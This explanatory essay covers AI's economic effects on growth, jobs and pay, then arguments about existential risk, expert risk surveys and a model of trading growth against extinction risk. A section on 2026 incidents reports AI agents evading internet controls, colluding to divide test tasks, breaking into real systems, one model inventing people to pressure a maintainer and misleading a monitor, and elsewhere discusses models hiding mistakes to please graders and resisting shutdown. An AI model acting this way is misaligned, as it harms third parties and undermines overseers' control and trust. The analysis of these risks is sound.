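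There is little evidence on whether AI will raise incomes in poorer countries. The Chinese writer 冷眸 (2026), in *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美* ("The winners from AI growth may not be only China and America"), reports a *Financial Times* survey in which about 54% of 94 economists expected many or nearly all G20 economies to gain significantly from AI over the next decade. But the G20 leaves out most of the poorest countries, and the same article cites International Monetary Fund research, which found that countries with more capital, better skills and stronger digital infrastructure adopt AI sooner. The early gains fit that pattern. According to 凤凰网's *AI助力全球经济跑赢趋势，风险向明年聚集* (2026), a Chinese news report on Bloomberg research, demand for AI chips helped give South Korea the largest upgrade to its 2026 growth forecast of any economy, while growth in emerging markets stayed weaker. Anton Korinek and Joseph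 Stiglitz warned in 2021 that AI could also make it harder for poorer countries to grow quickly in the way they did in the 20th century.

Very fast growth would make sharing affordable. If national income rose 10.8-fold, a 10% tax on it would raise more than the country's entire income today. That money could fund a universal basic income, which 37% of the economists in Karger and colleagues' survey supported, or a government job guarantee, which 14% supported. Far more of them, 72%, supported retraining, but it helps only while there are still jobs to retrain for. Other researchers want to change tax systems that charge employers for hiring people and let them deduct the cost of machines.

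These are mainly national policies, and a government can most easily tax the companies and shareholders in its jurisdiction. An American basic income would not help a call-centre worker in Manila who lost her job to an American model. The Philippines could tax local firms that use AI, but it would probably need an agreement with the United States to get a share of the developers' profits.

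## How AI may change work

Most people live on wages, so how widely the gains from AI spread depends heavily on what happens to jobs. Forecasts conflict. In *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) expect AI to reshape jobs by taking over some tasks and leaving others. They estimate that the US economy could create more jobs than automation replaces over the next decade, although about 11 million workers may have to change occupation. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, is more confident and has called talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense" (quoted in Fairlie and Wu, 2026, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*).

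Amodei thinks AI could replace far more paid work. In May 2025 he predicted that it could eliminate roughly half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) cite this forecast in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, their study of American payrolls. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei sees "a decent possibility" of large and lasting job losses whatever companies do to prevent them, because AI copies human thinking in general rather than one skill. Huang and Amodei both lead companies that profit from AI, so neither is impartial.

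A more optimistic forecast is that machines will free people from work they don't want to do. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes suggested that technology might cut the working week to 15 hours within a century.

### How automation affects jobs and pay

Economists usually analyse automation by dividing jobs into tasks. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) summarises the work of Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who distinguish between technology that takes tasks from workers and technology that creates new tasks in which people have the advantage.

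Suppose a translation agency needs ten hours of a translator's time for each contract, six of them for drafting. If AI takes over the drafting, the agency needs 60% fewer translator hours for the same number of contracts, a reduction known as the displacement effect.

Lower prices work in the other direction. If the AI costs almost nothing and competition forces the agency to pass on the saving, the price of a translation also falls by 60%, and customers order more. If orders double, translators work a fifth fewer hours than before. If orders triple, they work a fifth more. Their hours stay the same if orders rise to 2.5 times the old level, at which point customers spend as much on translation as they used to. If customers spend less than that, they have more money for other things, which creates jobs elsewhere, though not necessarily jobs that translators can do.

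AI can also create new tasks, such as checking its drafts. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that AI affects heavily. Where employers supported chatbot use, about one in five users had taken on entirely new tasks. Of all the new tasks workers described, 35% involved reviewing AI output or making sure it followed the rules, and 26% involved fitting AI into how the workplace ran.

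The number of tasks that AI can do is therefore a poor guide to job losses. Anthropic cites an estimate that language models could in theory perform 94% of the tasks in computing and mathematical jobs, but that figure leaves out extra demand and new tasks. The model also implies that mediocre automation can be worse for workers than excellent automation. A phone menu that costs nearly as much as the receptionist it replaces eliminates her job but barely lowers prices, so it creates little demand for other workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such inventions "so-so" technologies.

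When AI takes over part of a job, pay depends on how many people can do the tasks that remain. If AI drafts the routine passages of a contract and leaves the difficult legal ones, few people can do the remaining work, and their pay may rise. If it drafts the difficult passages and leaves the proofreading, many more people can do the job, and pay may fall even if employers hire more of them. Across the economy, wages tend to rise when demand for the remaining and new tasks grows faster than machines take over old ones, and to fall when it grows more slowly.

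### Why AI may differ from earlier machines

Past automation left other work for people to do. When electronic calculators replaced the clerks who did sums by hand, the clerks could learn work that calculators could not do. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) argues that AI may be different because its developers are trying to automate human intelligence itself. A system with general skills could learn new jobs as they appeared.

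In that case the reassuring part of the task model would no longer hold. Demand for translation could triple and new tasks could multiply, but AI would do the extra work too. Employers would also have little reason to pay a person more than the price of AI that does the task equally well. If AI could do an hour of a translator's work for $2, her hourly wage for that work would fall towards $2. She might still find a job, because computing power is limited and its owners would use it first where it earned most, but the remaining work might not pay enough to live on.

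Work that still needed a person would not face this pressure, and in Jones and Tonetti's model it is well paid because it is scarce. But many former office workers would need these jobs and would compete with one another for them. The worry is strongest if AI learns new tasks sooner and more cheaply than people can.

### The Remote Labor Index

Giving AI whole projects is one way to judge how close it is to replacing office workers. For the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues collected 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. A typical project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The researchers gave AI agents the same brief and files the professional had used, and three evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's.

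In the first test, in October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on only 2.5% of projects. Evaluators found poor quality in about 46% of the AI submissions, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. One agent submitted an eight-second video to a client who wanted eight minutes. The Center for AI Safety later recorded scores of 4.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 8.3% for Opus 4.8, and Claude Fable 5 then reached 15.8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%, about 16 times the best result 13 months earlier.

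The index leaves out much of what office workers do. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require talking to the client, such as tutoring, or working in a team, such as project management. They also left out physical work and work whose results take time to appear. Each project came with a complete brief, whereas many employees spend much of their time working out what needs to be done.

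A pass rate also counts a small project as much as a large one. Measured by value, the best agent in the first test completed only 1.2% of the work. An agent that succeeds on 41% of projects still fails on most of them, so an employer needs someone who can tell good work from bad. Even so, progress this fast makes it risky to plan a career around what AI can't do today.

### What has happened to jobs so far

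The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if they had kept growing as they did from 2005 to 2019. The estimate comes from *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies labour markets, and RAISE US, a non-profit that helps workers adapt to AI. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say companies are hiring fewer people rather than laying them off. They caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

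The timing suggests that AI did not start the decline in white-collar employment. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that employment in the main white-collar industries peaked in November 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that month, too late to have caused it. But those industries kept producing more with fewer people. AI or other technology could explain this by raising productivity, but companies could also have been cutting surplus staff they hired during the pandemic.

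The August 2026 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP, which cover between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at its client firms. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed ones, compared with a gap of 15% a year earlier. Older workers show no comparable gap, and the study finds no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

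Several details suggest that AI is the cause. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to replace tasks, and employment is flat or rising where they use it mainly to assist. The gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when the researchers leave out technology firms. But it shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap. The 19% may also overstate the number of jobs lost, because a graduate who can't find work as a programmer and joins a building firm lowers employment in the exposed group and raises it in the comparison group. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the results as early indicators rather than proof.

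Other studies disagree about how much AI is hurting young workers. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau paper, finds that among new graduates most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because more of them took jobs in lower-paying industries. Fairlie and Wu found no jump in unemployment among recent graduates as a whole in the summer of 2026, even after counting those who wanted a job but weren't actively looking. The results may be compatible, since losses among the most exposed graduates can be too small to show up in the average for all graduates, and the unemployment rate doesn't count people who settle for a worse job.

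Denmark has better records of who uses AI, but two Danish studies also disagree. Humlum and Vestergaard linked their survey to official records up to December 2024 and found no effect on earnings or hours, ruling out an average effect on earnings larger than 2%. They also concluded that firms adopting AI were not driving the fall in early-career jobs. In a Danish central bank paper, *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) followed firms that first used AI in 2023 until late 2025, about a year beyond the end of Humlum and Vestergaard's data. By then, these firms employed 11% fewer people than their earlier growth predicted, relative to similar firms without AI. The whole shortfall came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which had hired less. The effect is so far too small to show in national employment.

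The extra year could explain part of the difference, but neither it nor a better survey can show what caused the shortfall, because a firm may adopt AI to help it carry out existing plans to shrink or expand. *We can finally say AI isn't killing jobs* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that American companies that invested heavily in AI increased their staff by about 10% over two years, and their entry-level staff by 12%. But AI adopters were already growing faster than other firms, and Kharazian works for Ramp, a financial technology company, and used data on its customers' spending.

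Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, tried to isolate AI's effect on hiring by studying the foreign affiliates of companies that had adopted AI, since a parent company's decision to adopt AI depends less on an affiliate's own hiring plans. Using employment records from 41 countries, they found that the share of junior staff fell, mainly because the affiliates added senior staff rather than cut junior jobs.

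AI has probably begun to reduce hiring for some entry-level office jobs without yet reducing overall employment. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he expected AI to have displaced more workers by now. However, the latest payroll data end in June 2026, before the release of the models that do best on the Remote Labor Index.

### What people could lose besides pay

Work gives people bargaining power as well as income. Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents on economic policy, points out that workers can demand better pay and conditions when jobs are plentiful, because they have other offers. If employers needed few workers, a strike would cost them little.

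Pessimists extend this argument to politics. Governments need people to pay taxes, run offices and serve in the army, which gives the public some protection against abusive rulers. Amodei warns that a fully automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that human soldiers might refuse. Gina Raimondo, the former US commerce secretary who co-founded RAISE US, worries about the unrest that would come before governments reached that point. In an interview for Boak's *AI is plowing through the workplace* (2026), she spoke of unemployment high enough to "destabilize our country and our democracy".

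One reply is that people don't need a job to vote. Pensioners do little paid work and still have great influence in most democracies. Oil-rich countries give a rough idea of what happens when a government depends less on its people's labour. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, while several Gulf monarchies fund generous public services but allow their citizens little say in government. People can therefore keep their political rights after losing economic importance, but generous benefits are no substitute for those rights. Much depends on how strong a country's institutions are before the change begins.

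Many people also get a sense of purpose from their work. Amodei considers this ultimately more important than the loss of income. He is optimistic that people could live "lives of deep purpose" even if AI were better than everyone at everything, but he thinks society would have to work out how, and that policy can only buy time. Many jobs are dull or exhausting, and people might be delighted to give them up on full pay. Losing a job is different when it also takes away a person's daily routine, colleagues and feeling of being useful. The loss might hurt less if few people worked, since nobody would feel left behind, but the years when many people still had jobs could be very hard for those who didn't.

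AI has not yet brought much extra leisure to people who keep their jobs. When Humlum and Vestergaard asked Danish workers what they did with the time chatbots saved them, 85% said they used it for other tasks at work.

### Why firms may not adjust well on their own

Dasdan offers an explanation for why the short working week Keynes predicted never came. In his model, a new technology raises output per hour, and each firm can either cut hours while keeping output and workers' pay the same, or keep hours the same and sell more. Total customer spending is fixed, so a firm can grow only by taking sales from its rivals.

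Suppose two equal firms compete for $100 million of sales, and AI doubles what each can produce in an hour. Energy and other running costs are $10 million for a firm that keeps its old hours and $5 million for one that halves them. The table shows one firm's profit before wages. Wages are the same in every case.

| | Rival halves its hours | Rival keeps its hours |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm halves its hours** | $45 million | $28.3 million |
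| **Firm keeps its hours** | $56.7 million | $40 million |

Whatever its rival does, each firm earns more by keeping its hours. Both therefore do so, and each makes $40 million when it could have made $45 million, while their workers miss out on a much shorter week. In general, this is the only stable outcome if every firm's running costs at full hours are below

*r* × *α* × *σ*(1 − *σ*) / (*σ* + *α*(1 − *σ*)),

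where *r* is total sales, *α* is the factor by which productivity rises and *σ* is the firm's market share when every firm restrains itself. In the example the limit is $33.3 million. With higher running costs than that, the extra sales would no longer pay for the longer hours.

The mathematics is sound, but the model leaves out customers. When both firms keep their working hours unchanged, customers get twice as much for the same $100 million. Workers are customers too, and many may prefer cheaper goods to more free time. Dasdan acknowledges that his result covers only firms and their workers and doesn't show that society as a whole loses.

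History also only partly fits the model. American output per hour rose about sixfold between 1930 and 2007, while annual hours per worker fell by only about a fifth between 1929 and 2000. But annual hours in industrialised countries fell from above 3,000 in 1870 to between about 1,350 and 1,900 in 2000, and they still differ greatly between countries that compete in the same markets. Dasdan cites research by Alberto Alesina and colleagues that attributes most of the gap between American and European hours to European labour regulations promoted by unions. So competition makes shorter hours difficult, but governments and unions can still secure them.

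The model also assumes that everyone keeps their job and their pay, so it can't explain layoffs. Dasdan only conjectures that the same logic applies to wages and job security. For example, a company that replaces an employee who earns $60,000 a year with AI that costs $20,000 saves $40,000 a year. But she loses her wages, taxpayers may pay for her benefits and retraining, and local shops lose some of her spending. A company that kept her could lose business to a rival that switched to AI.

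When automation saves more than it costs other people, it is better to allow it and compensate them than to prevent it. It becomes a coordination failure when companies automate even though they would all be better off if none did. The most plausible example is the training of young workers. Companies need experienced staff, but junior staff are expensive to train and may then leave for a competitor. If AI can do the junior work, each company may prefer to stop training beginners and hire experienced people from its rivals. If they all do this, they eventually run short of experienced people. The fall in junior hiring is consistent with this pattern, though the shortage would do companies less harm if AI learned to do the senior jobs in time.

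### Help for displaced workers

Governments can share the cost of adjustment so that it doesn't fall only on people who lose their jobs. Amodei proposes wage insurance, which covers part of the lost pay when someone has to take a lower-paid job, and tax breaks for employers who avoid layoffs. The tax breaks would slow the gains from AI as well as the job losses, but he accepts this because he expects higher productivity to make up for it.

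Retraining is popular but hard to do on the necessary scale. Ramírez and colleagues estimate that only about one in seven workers who have to change occupation could do so with little or no retraining, and that about 85% of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate. RAISE US, whose partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic, has more than $500 million to spend on education and training. That would come to about $45 each for 11 million workers. The group plans to test programmes in four states first, so its money could go further if governments copied the ones that worked.

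Sperling would rather create jobs than compensate people for losing them. He wants governments to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to pay for more work in care, education and public services. This would protect workers' bargaining power as well as their income, and much of the work needs doing anyway. The policy would be harder to justify if AI and robots could do those jobs better, because the public would be paying for worse services to keep people employed.

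Amodei thinks a large part of the workforce would probably need long-term income support if demand for labour fell permanently. He suggests investment accounts for everyone or a universal basic income, which could be funded by taxes on AI companies or capital gains. Workers would be more likely to win this support while employers still needed them, which is a reason to agree on it before the jobs have gone.

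## Why pessimists expect catastrophe, and the replies

The third premise of the optimistic argument is that good governance can make the risk of existential catastrophe small. The best-known attack on this premise is the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, and Soares is its president. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they conclude that, by default, people who build superhuman AI will lose control of it.

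Yudkowsky and Soares are generally optimistic about technology. In *Are you just pessimistic?*, a reply to readers of the book, they describe themselves as keener than most people on nuclear power, genetic engineering and new drugs. They expect a wonderful future if humanity avoids wiping itself out. Their case against superintelligence rests on three claims: training does not determine an AI's aims, a capable system would harm people in pursuing its aims, and people would not get a second try.

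### Does training fix an AI's aims?

Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers inside it until its answers score well, not by writing in its aims directly, and many different aims could produce the same answers. A model that aimed to help people would behave like one that aimed to please its graders as long as only real help pleased the graders. If the second model later learned that it could score just as well by hiding a mistake, it would hide the mistake.

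Soares compares AI training to evolution in an interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking. Human ancestors evolved a taste for sugar and fat, which led them to eat well when such food was scarce. Once people invented fast food, the same taste began to make them ill. Technology had widened a small gap between what evolution favoured and what people enjoyed. Soares expects the helpfulness of today's AI to break down in a similar way as systems become more capable.

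Evolution is an imperfect comparison because it could not look ahead, whereas developers can test a model in thousands of situations and retrain it when it goes wrong. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, adds that models first pick up many humanlike motives and characters from a vast amount of human writing, and that later training mostly selects among these. If that is right, a model's aims start out much closer to human aims than randomly chosen ones would be.

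Pessimists answer that a model's good behaviour in tests cannot show which aim produced it. Amodei partly agrees, since models are known to behave differently in different circumstances and not all humanlike motives are reassuring. He suggests that a model might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, or decide that humanity deserves to die for how it treats animals.

### Would a capable system harm people?

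Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more money, computing power and freedom from interference, so a very capable AI would have a reason to gain power and to stop people from switching it off. Yudkowsky and Soares add that keeping people alive and well is rarely the most efficient way to achieve something else.

Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a prediction that in 200 years there will be exactly eight whales, all purple. Anyone could invent hundreds of stories in which this comes true, but it is too specific to happen unless something powerful is trying to bring it about. They think a good future for people under superintelligence is just as specific, so they dismiss hopeful stories about it as wishful thinking.

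The comparison with eight purple whales is weaker than it looks because thousands of people are trying to produce AI that treats humans well, while nobody is trying to produce the whales. Most conceivable aims may be bad for us, but that makes a bad aim likely only if training selects among them more or less blindly. The example adds little for anyone who doubts that it does.

Amodei objects that pessimists mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof. He thinks they assume an AI will pursue one narrow goal relentlessly, while the models his company studies are much messier. Yudkowsky has replied that the number of goals makes no difference, because a superintelligence with a hundred goals could still find a use for every resource on Earth. That answers the objection about a single goal but doesn't address relentlessness. Many people would like to be richer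 but wouldn't steal, and training might give an AI similar scruples. Pessimists expect such scruples to weaken as developers reward models for getting results on harder and longer tasks.

Other critics complain about the lack of evidence. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* points out that nearly every chapter of the book opens with an allegory or is a fictional story. Yudkowsky and Soares say readers should judge the argument and ignore the number of gloomy or happy tales. That is reasonable, but it is much easier for such an argument to show that a danger is plausible than that disaster is nearly certain.

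### Would there be a second try?

Engineers usually learn from failures, as when investigators find the cause of an aircraft crash and manufacturers fix it. A superintelligence that had escaped human control might prevent anyone from correcting the mistake. Adler, in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates the problem with space probes. Engineers can only approximate the conditions a probe will meet on Mars until it enters the atmosphere, and NASA seems to have lost the Mars Polar Lander to something they had not anticipated. The book argues that controlling superintelligence would be harder still, because AI companies' engineering is far less precise than that of rocket scientists.

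One reply is that AI improves in steps, so developers can study the failures of weaker systems and use trusted models to check more capable ones. But a weak system can't take over the world, so testing it doesn't show how a system capable of doing so would behave. Most of what developers learn should carry over if each model is only slightly more capable than the last, but much less will if AI systems begin to design their successors and capabilities jump.

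*If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, concludes that Yudkowsky and Soares's book proves "a fair bit less than what it states", though the reviewer agrees with about half of what they say. Doubts about each step compound, so someone who thought each of the three claims 60% likely, given that the ones before it were true, would put the chance of catastrophe at about 22%, which is far from certain but also far from safe. Yudkowsky and Soares say that even someone who thought the chances were fifty-fifty would have more than enough reason to support an aggressive international response.

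### Amodei's middle position

*The Adolescence of Technology* rejects both the view that AI cannot turn on people and the view that it inevitably will. Amodei asks readers to imagine powerful AI as a new country of 50 million geniuses that appears around 2027. A national security adviser would worry that the country had hostile aims, that terrorists would use its citizens' skills, or that a dictator or company would use it to seize power. She would also worry about mass unemployment and unforeseen side effects.

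Amodei thinks such a country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. He doesn't think it is likely to choose to, but he says training is more like growing something than building it, and often produces behaviour nobody intended. As models get better at long tasks, some of that behaviour could become persistent and dangerous. This version of the pessimists' case is harder to refute because it doesn't depend on any particular account of how AI would go wrong, but it can't be used to estimate how likely disaster is. Amodei says only that the odds are good if people act decisively and carefully.

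He therefore wants limited rules now and stricter ones if the evidence of danger grows. This plan works only if AI causes serious but survivable trouble before any catastrophe. Someone who believes there will be no second try has good reason to object, since the clearest evidence might arrive too late to act on.

### What AI agents did in 2026

Roughly that kind of trouble occurred in July 2026, when AI agents attacked real computer systems during security tests without anyone telling them to. The largest case involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of Hugging Face and of OpenAI's own research systems. Axios reports that they carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend.

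The agents were trying to pass a test of 898 tasks. They were supposed to work separately, but they found ways to exchange messages and divide up the work. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% were among the 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved. Some agents noticed that the attack was wrong and refused to join. Others had doubts but carried on after a message from another agent. Most already had the answer they needed, but kept going because they misunderstood how the test was scored.

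The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, found a similar problem in its own tests that month. Its *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure its maintainer, who refused. The institute found no resulting harm. It had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off filters that normally block cyberattacks.

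Anthropic also searched its own records and found four incidents in which Claude models had gained access to other organisations' systems. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise allowed it to attack. In another, a research model stopped when it realised the systems were real, though it usually carried on when Anthropic reran the situation.

These cases are good evidence that training does not yet reliably make models respect limits. Neither company wanted this behaviour, and Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal that it could be so severe. The models often reasoned that their targets were part of a simulation, but *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5's reasons for thinking so were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly,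 it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

The evidence that AI will seek power for its own purposes is much weaker. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its four cases, and UK AISI also thinks the agents were trying to complete the task they had. The OpenAI case comes closest to what Yudkowsky and Soares predict. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began gaining access and information that might help the group, though the group had formed to pass a test.

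It is hard to say how often any of this would happen elsewhere. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 broke the rules in 9 of its 43 runs, but those were difficult hacking exercises, some misconfigured in a way that led the model to conclude there was no permitted solution. OpenAI found that the instructions and software ordinary ChatGPT users get could reduce its model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold.

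Developers learned from these failures. When Anthropic recreated one scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. But oversight had been poor. An OpenAI team saw early signs in late May, but the company did not connect its agents to the Hugging Face attack until 20 July. Anthropic also found that one of its newer monitoring tools would have missed the worst Claude incident, because the model's reasoning misled the tool into treating everything as unreal. To make the risk small, good governance will need better monitoring than the leading companies had in the summer of 2026.

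### Catastrophe without a rogue AI

Amodei also fears that a state or company with the most capable systems could use obedient AI to dominate everyone else. Past dictatorships have ended when officials changed sides, opponents organised, foreign armies won or the ruler died without a strong successor. AI officials might never change sides, AI surveillance could find opponents early, and a regime with a large enough technical lead could defeat any foreign army. Better alignment would not help against this danger, since a perfectly obedient AI is more useful to a tyrant than an unreliable one.

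The main reason for hope is that several companies and countries have AI of similar quality, so anyone who tried to seize power would face rivals with comparable tools. A lead of a few months might still become decisive if AI made research much faster. Spreading powerful AI more widely would protect against tyranny, but would also give more terrorists access to it.

People might also lose control without anyone seizing it, which some researchers call gradual disempowerment. Growiec and Prettner argue that competing firms may hand over decisions to AI one after another, and their argument applies to other institutions too. A ministry might let AI draft its budget because the drafts are better, and a court might let it prepare judgments because the backlog is long. Each choice could be sensible, but after twenty years, elections might continue as before while nobody in government understood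 the decisions well enough to change them.

People already rely on experts and machines they don't understand, and remain in charge because they can dismiss the experts and replace the machines. AI that worked faithfully for citizens could even help them monitor their governments. So the danger depends on whether people could still take decisions back from AI, and whether those able to do so would have any reason to. No single event would reveal the loss of control, which makes the account hard to test and the process easy to overlook.

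### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that AI will change the world fast enough to cause the catastrophes pessimists expect. Their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* groups AI with electricity, the car and the internet, according to Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). They don't claim that AI is unimportant.

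They distinguish between inventing a technology, turning it into useful products, and spreading it through society. In an example from a review in the law journal Jotwell, building a new language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and persuading law firms everywhere to use it is diffusion. Most recent progress in AI has been invention. Diffusion is slow because people have to change habits, rules and organisations, so society has time to notice and fix problems.

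The impressive models of 2026 do not refute this view, because it concerns how fast people adopt AI more than how capable AI is. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that one product should not change anybody's mind about the direction of AI, even though some readers had come round to their view after finding GPT-5 disappointing. The economic data so far also fit slow adoption.

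But slow diffusion offers less protection against the dangers that worry Yudkowsky and Soares, which can arise inside AI laboratories before a model is released. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model that OpenAI had never released. An AI company can also use a new model in its own research immediately, without waiting for law firms or hospitals to adopt it. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply from 2026, suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may be so, but it doesn't show that they are wrong about the economy, and their view is still a good reason to doubt forecasts of sudden mass unemployment.

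### Failed predictions and survival so far

Sceptics also point out that predictions of doom have a bad record. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, but they did not. In 2019 OpenAI at first held back the full version of its GPT-2 language model for fear of misuse, and the later release did no obvious harm. Such mistakes are a good reason to trust confident pessimists less. But the record on human extinction can only contain failed predictions, because nobody would be left to record a correct one.

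Survival is good evidence only about dangers that people have faced. Suppose natural disasters such as asteroid strikes had a 1 in 10,000 chance of wiping out humanity each year. The chance of lasting 200,000 years would then be about two in a billion, so the true danger is almost certainly smaller. But nobody has yet lived alongside a superintelligence. People who think it would be harmless and people who think it would kill everyone both expect humanity to be alive in December 2026, so its survival doesn't favour either view. It counts only against the prediction that the models already in use would destroy the world.

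### How likely do experts think it is?

The largest survey of specialists is now three years old. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 who had published in leading AI journals or at leading conferences. AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, ran it again in 2024, but in 2025 its *FAQ* still listed the results as coming soon. The table compares the 2023 survey with other estimates.

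| Who answered | When | What they estimated | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | October 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% (median) |
| Other researchers in the same survey | October 2023 | Human inability to control AI causes the same outcomes | 10% (median) |
| AI experts in a Forecasting Research Institute tournament | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% (median) |
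| Forecasters with excellent records, same tournament | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.4% (median) |
| Users of the forecasting site Metaculus | Early 2025 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | About 8% |
| 59 people at a summit on existential risk | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | 25% (median) |

Some of the differences come from the questions. Disempowerment is a broader category than extinction, and the summit's question covered every cause, not just AI. Wording can also change the answer when it logically shouldn't. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so the probability of those outcomes through loss of control can't be higher than their probability from AI overall. But the researchers asked about loss of control gave a median twice as high.

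The groups also differ. People who attend a summit on existential risk were probably worried already, but they have also thought about the subject for longer than most AI researchers. The forecasters have proved their skill on questions that resolve within months or a few years, but nobody knows how well that skill carries over to forecasts about 2100. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* found that researchers who described their worries in their own words mostly wrote about more immediate social problems. This is compatible with the 5% median, since a person can take a small chance of extinction seriously and still mention other worries first.

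Estimates also depend on whether people expect superintelligence to arrive at all. If two people thought it would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it arrived, but one thought it 90% likely to arrive this century and the other 10%, their overall estimates would be 18% and 2%. Every estimate in the table predates the incidents of July 2026 and most of that year's progress.

These numbers show that many people who know AI well think the risk is far too large to ignore, though few share Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty. They don't measure the danger the way crash statistics measure the danger of driving, and averaging them would not produce a better number. They do give a range of risks against which to test any argument about whether to build superintelligence. If a case for going ahead works at a 0.4% risk but fails at 10%, it depends on a number nobody knows.

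## Trading income and longer lives against a chance of extinction

To decide whether to build AI, people need to know both how large the risk is and how much risk the gains would justify. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) tried to calculate the second amount with two simple models. He starts from what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, which means that a typical American would pay about $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying.

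For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, $10 million comes to $250,000 per year of life. The average American consumes about $40,000 of goods and services a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. Jones uses this figure of six throughout.

### When to switch the AI off

In the first model, AI raises consumption at a rate *g* for as long as it runs, and each year of running it carries a chance δ of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years, *T*, to run it. To keep the mathematics simple, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and the survivors enjoy the higher consumption for ever. If consumption today is 1, society should choose the *T* that maximises

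e^(−δ*T*) × *u*(e^(*gT*)).

The first part is the chance of survival. The second is utility, which measures how good a year of life is at a given level of consumption, with death counting as zero.

One more year of AI raises consumption by *g* in every later year, but brings a chance δ of losing all those years. If a year of life is worth *v* years of consumption, the expected loss is δ × *v*. Society should therefore keep the AI running until δ × *v* equals *g*, or

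*v* = *g*/δ.

There is a stopping point because *v* rises as people get richer. Extra money matters less to them, and they have more to lose by dying.

Suppose growth is 10% a year and the extinction risk is 1%. A year of life is worth six years of consumption today, so the first year's risk is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption. Growth adds 10%, so the AI is worth running. Society should stop running it when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how quickly extra income loses its value. When γ is 1 (log utility), every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and when it is 3, a quarter as much.

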